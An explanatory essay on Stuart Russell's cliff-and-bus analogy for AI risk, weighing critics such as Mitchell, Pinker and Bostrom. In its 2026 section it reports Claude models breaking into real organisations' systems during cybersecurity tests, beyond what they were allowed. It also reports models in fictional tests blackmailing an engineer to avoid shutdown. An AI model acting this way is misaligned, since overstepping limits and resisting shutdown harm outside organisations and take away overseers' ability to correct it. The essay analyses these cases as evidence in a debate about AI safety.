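Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests of AI into one scale for comparing models over time. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Epoch AI estimates that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is good evidence that progress has not stalled, but it doesn't show how far off human-level AI is. A single score also hides how much a model's ability varies between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier leader, scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

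AI has advanced most dramatically in mathematics. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, describes researchers' reaction to such results as "a mix of fascination and unease".

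Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them at once. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research, where companies care much more about whether a change improves their models than about theory. That is reasonable, but testing a change on a very large model takes far more time and money than checking a proof.

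AI does worse at some ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Under the expert panel's definition, AGI has to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so these models do not seem to qualify. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

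### What might run short

The bus could still run out of fuel, or at least slow down. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate how fast the supply has been growing. Over the past decade, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Together these give the growth in "effective compute":

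1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10, which makes a thousandfold increase in three years.

Of these, growth in spending is probably the most likely to stop. If spending on hardware stopped growing, the total would still grow by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, and a thousandfold increase would take between four and five years. But this assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms just as quickly without a growing supply of computers to test them on. Erdil's doubts about the intelligence explosion are a reason to question that assumption.

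The latest AI100 panel warned that high-quality data may also run short. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome this shortage fairly smoothly by training AI on data it generates by acting in simulations and in the real world. That should be easiest where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics.

Good ideas are harder to measure. If every equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute yields only one step a year, but if ability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress will be explosive. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can yet give a definite answer. They think current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade, but also that AI's help with research could speed up progress further.

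Even if AI stopped getting more capable, its present abilities would become much cheaper. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Lower costs alone would not produce human-level AI, but they would let many more people run experiments that might lead to a better method.

Russell himself suspects that language models are a detour, and he thinks AI researchers are still missing many basic concepts. In 2025, after some people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, he warned the *Financial Times* that investors might all "run for the exits". He compared this to the AI winter of the 1980s, when AI systems were not making money and funding dried up, The Decoder reports. Like the bus driver in his analogy, he seems to think progress could stall, but he doesn't tell people to relax.

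One reason is the economic value of AGI, which Russell put at 15 quadrillion dollars or more in the 2024 talk. Even a trillion-dollar investment in data centres is small by comparison. He said that the incentive to invest grows with every step closer to AGI. His figure is extremely rough, but the incentive is real. If language models or any other single method failed, companies would still have strong reason to try another.

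No one can say when the missing concepts will turn up, either. Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that the breakthroughs needed for general-purpose AI are much harder to predict than steady improvement. One could come as suddenly as Szilard's idea for a chain reaction. If language models turn out not to be the route to general-purpose AI, some of the work on controlling them will be wasted, which is a reason to do more work that doesn't depend on a particular method. Russell's proposal is an example, since it would change what machines are designed to achieve, whichever method engineers use to build them.

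A collapse in investment would probably delay human-level AI without preventing it. AI research recovered from the AI winter of the 1980s. Under the rule about preparation time, a five-year delay helps only if people spend it preparing. But a crash that ended funding for AI research might also end funding for work on controlling AI.

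## Replies about the cliff, the driver and the brakes

Many of Russell's critics doubt that there is a cliff or think that braking would cause more deaths than it prevented. Neither objection depends on the bus running out of fuel. The analogy has a single driver, who dismisses the danger, whereas several companies are now racing each other and some of their leaders admit the danger.

### Intelligence and common sense

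In his 2019 op-ed, Russell imagined a superintelligent climate system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by getting rid of people. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, replied in the same newspaper within the month. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, she argued that such a machine may be a myth, because it would surpass people at everything, including social skills and general wisdom, yet lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted this solution.

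Mitchell argues that emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from human intelligence. In her view, engineers could not simply insert a goal into a generally intelligent machine. Its goals would develop along with its other abilities as it took part in human society, and its values and social judgment would restrain how it pursued them. She borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not", because people can't use the fast calculations inside their own neurons to add up a grocery bill.

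Mitchell says she can't prove any of this. Hofstadter's guess was rather good, since language models make mistakes in long sums that the hardware they run on could do perfectly. But a model can write and run a short program to do the sum, so this weakness hardly limits it.

Russell had already answered a similar argument from Rodney Brooks. He wrote that if the best plan for achieving a machine's goal harms people, the goal must have left out something people value. The machine may know that its plan does harm, but nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care. His answer draws on David Hume's distinction between knowing how to get something and wanting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's modern version, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go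 to addresses divisible by 17.

Russell's reply is effective against part of Mitchell's argument. A machine with general intelligence would probably have to understand what people want, but it could use that understanding against them, as a con artist does. Mitchell could answer that the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely in a machine that learns from people. That is a fair point, and experiments can help settle which combinations are likely.

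### Pinker's objections

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, also accepts Hume's distinction, but he thinks it makes AI less frightening. Debating Russell on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he said people expect a clever machine to seek power because natural selection happened to give humans both intelligence and a drive to compete. Engineers need not build in that drive, he argued. Self-preservation isn't automatic either, since a phone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee will die to defend its colony.

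The phone is a poor example, because Russell's off-switch argument is about machines that make plans, and a phone doesn't. The bee fits Russell's view quite well, since he thinks a machine would protect itself only as a means to its goal and would sacrifice itself if the goal required it.

Pinker's main objection was that the stories of accidental disaster are "self-refuting". They require engineers foolish enough to give a machine a single goal and control of the planet without testing it first, and a machine foolish enough to pursue that goal whatever else happened. He argued that even a car is designed with more than one goal in mind, since it has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine.

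Russell answered that the number of goals makes no difference, because any list of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures. Engineers might list a thousand things people care about and still miss a million. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. A powerful machine will often push whatever is missing from the list to an extreme, because doing so helps it achieve the listed goals.

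For example, suppose that a machine divides 100 units of land among farms, housing and forest. People care about all three, with each extra unit mattering less than the last:

value to people = √farms + √housing + √forest

The engineers forget the forest, so the machine maximises only √farms + √housing.

| Plan | Farms | Housing | Forest | Machine's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
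| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Machine's choice | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Neither of the machine's two goals is to destroy forests, but it clears them all because its objective leaves them out. Adding the preservation of forests to the objective would fix the problem if somebody noticed the omission in time.

Pinker argued that thorough testing would deal with omissions. Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a flaw in its arithmetic. He said that to test a superintelligence properly, engineers would have to simulate the whole world and every way the machine might be used. He also recalled Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, saying that only someone extremely stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun said that Facebook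 had stopped doing that years ago because it was the wrong objective. The story is Russell's own account, but it is awkward for Pinker because Facebook's engineers were not stupid and had still used the wrong objective.

Pinker also objected to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. On that reasoning, he said, people should prepare for toxic killer gerbils. Russell asked whether Pinker would be so relaxed if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. Pinker is right that such multiplication can justify almost any expense, but Russell's case doesn't depend on it, since most experts don't consider human-level AI a remote possibility. Pinker's worry about neglecting climate change and pandemics is more serious, though it is a reason to limit spending on AI safety, not to ignore the problem.

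The two men's views were closer than they sounded. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make the technology safe or strongly restrict it.

### What AI models did in 2026

Some of those warnings may already have come. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

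The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. This resembles the machine Russell described, which continues even when it has information about a harm.

The incident also counts against Pinker's confidence in testing, because Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe. The engineers did not have to be idiots for it to happen. They had trained one version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises in respecting boundaries and another without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake.

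Other findings are more encouraging for the critics. The models never pursued any goal beyond the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. One stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, although reruns suggest that this was partly luck. In later simulations, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all of those harmful runs, the model's written reasoning correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

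*Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, looked back at fictional tests in which Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model, which had the goal of serving American interests, reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". This is almost exactly Russell's argument about the off switch. But Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which led the model to treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and behave as AIs often do in science fiction. The blackmail may therefore be better evidence of imitation than of planning.

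Training the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning carefully about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with about a tenth as much text. Training on these conversations also improved behaviour on a broader assessment, whereas training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

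These results give Mitchell some support. Language models do absorb values from human writing, and teaching them the reasons for good behaviour helped in situations unlike the ones in training. But the models probably learned to blackmail from human writing too, and giving them better values took deliberate work, so understanding people was not enough to make the models safe.

This evidence is harder to apply to superintelligence. Mythos 5 shows that a capable machine can recognise a possible harm without avoiding it, but Mitchell could reply that it doesn't yet have the general intelligence that would restrain it. The success of the new training is evidence only about present models. Anthropic warns that a more capable model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Engineers also train these models on many rewards and examples, so the models are imperfect tests of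 Russell's argument about a machine that pursues one fixed objective extremely well.

### The benefits and the cost of delay

Some objections apply even if the cliff is real. Oren Etzioni objects that gloomy predictions often overlook AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, put it more strongly: "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars".

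Russell finds this bizarre, since nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. If AI had no benefits, he writes, nobody would be building it and there would be no risk to discuss. And if people fail to manage the risks, they won't get the benefits. His example is nuclear power, where the yearly growth in capacity from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of what it was just before the Chernobyl disaster.

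In their debate, Pinker used nuclear power to make the opposite point. He thinks exaggerated fear held it back and left the world burning fossil fuels, which have killed far more people. Both could be right. A safer reactor at Chernobyl would have prevented the accident and much of the fear, but a society can also give up too much after an accident. So the example supports safety work but doesn't show how much delay is worthwhile.

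Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate the best time to develop superintelligence. He did much to draw attention to its danger, so his conclusion surprised some readers. He rejects comparisons to Russian roulette and instead compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a controllable superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

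In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it now rather than never raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true whenever x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%.

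Few people propose never building superintelligence, so it is more useful to compare building it now with building it later. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Suppose superintelligence could have saved them all, but launching it now has a one in ten chance of killing all eight billion people, which is 800 million expected deaths. The delay would then be worthwhile if it removed the whole risk, but not if it removed only half. Bostrom also weighs deaths during the wait against progress on safety in fuller models, where the best delay is usually less than ten years and often zero. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

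In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which matters to many people. He doubts that most people would accept a large risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk for the whole world without the consent of a solid majority. Unlike a heart patient who chooses surgery for himself, the passengers on the bus have not been asked for their consent.

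Bostrom acknowledges the first limitation, and he warns in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors affect the best overall timing. His calculation still usefully corrects the analogy, in which braking has no downside for the passengers. Anyone who wants a delay should be able to say how much safer it would make people.

### Steering instead of stopping

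Russell's main proposal in 2019 was to steer the bus rather than stop it. Engineers would replace the standard model with machines whose only purpose is to give people what they want. These machines would start out uncertain what that is and learn about it from human behaviour. In *Human Compatible*, he explains why such a machine would let people switch it off.

Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. A machine is considering a plan that has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 30% chance of costing her 20. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let her switch it off if she objects. If she judges the plan correctly, the expected values are:

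- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- letting her decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The machine does best by letting her decide, because her objection gives it information it lacks. If it were certain that the plan was good, her decision would add nothing and it would have no reason to wait for her. The argument also weakens if she often misjudges what is good for her.

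Russell admits other difficulties. People's wishes change, and changing them might be easier for a machine than satisfying them. He did not expect the problem to be easy, and he told Pinker that no design could entirely prevent a machine from influencing people's wishes and that nobody knows which influences are reasonable.

Since then Russell has put more emphasis on the brakes. In January 2026 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that nobody should create AGI until there is a clear way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He denied that this was a demand for a ban. He also pointed out that many of the promised benefits don't require AGI. His example was AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, a specialised tool whose developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024. This point is a good answer to Etzioni and Zuckerberg, whose examples were medicine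 and cars. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, because specialised tools might take much longer to defeat ageing, or might never do so.

### More than one driver

Russell now describes drivers who admit they might reach the cliff. He told Handelsblatt that AI companies put the chance of human extinction, if they succeed, at 10% to 50%, depending on whom one asks. His gut feeling, in line with his 2025 warning about investors, was that the necessary breakthroughs had only about a 25% chance of arriving before the investment bubble bursts.

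In February, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Russell said he believed that the head of each leading AI company "wants to disarm". He added that none of them could do so "unilaterally", because their investors would fire them (Forster, 2026, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that analysts expected AI infrastructure spending in the United States alone to exceed $600 billion this year.

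The leaders could be sincere and still not brake. Suppose that five companies are racing and the chance of disaster is 10%. If one drops out, the other four carry on and the chance falls only to 9%, so that company has given up its business for a small reduction in risk. If all five stopped, the chance would fall almost to zero. Each leader might prefer that outcome and still decide to keep going. The prize for winning gives them another reason to keep going. In May, Russell testified as a paid expert for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and that this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*.

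The original driver is at fault for giving a reassurance he can't support. A leader in a race may be honest about the danger and still be at fault for driving. Competition excuses only some of this, since nobody forced these companies to enter the race. The judge in the OpenAI case pointed out that Musk, who calls AI a danger, had founded an AI company of his own. It is also hard to know what the leaders want. Russell says some of them told him privately, but Häggström suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is motivated more by glory and ambition than by commercial pressure. Both accounts are judgments about other people's motives, and Russell's is more flattering to the companies.

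A race also changes the remedy. Passengers with a single driver need only persuade or replace him, but persuading one driver in a race achieves little because the others would overtake him. Russell appeals to governments because only they can impose a rule that binds every company, which would let each one slow down without losing its place. He told Forster that letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was a "total dereliction of duty". His proposals include a list of acts that no AI system may ever commit, such as copying itself without permission or helping terrorists to build biological weapons.

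Governments also compete with each other, so a country that slows its own companies may worry about falling behind. The three summits before New Delhi had produced only voluntary promises from companies. A binding agreement would need a way to check that everyone obeyed it. Anthropic itself now supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of AI development. Russell told Pinker in 2020 that early warnings would probably lead to strong restrictions, but a company or country that acts alone on a warning still risks falling behind its competitors.
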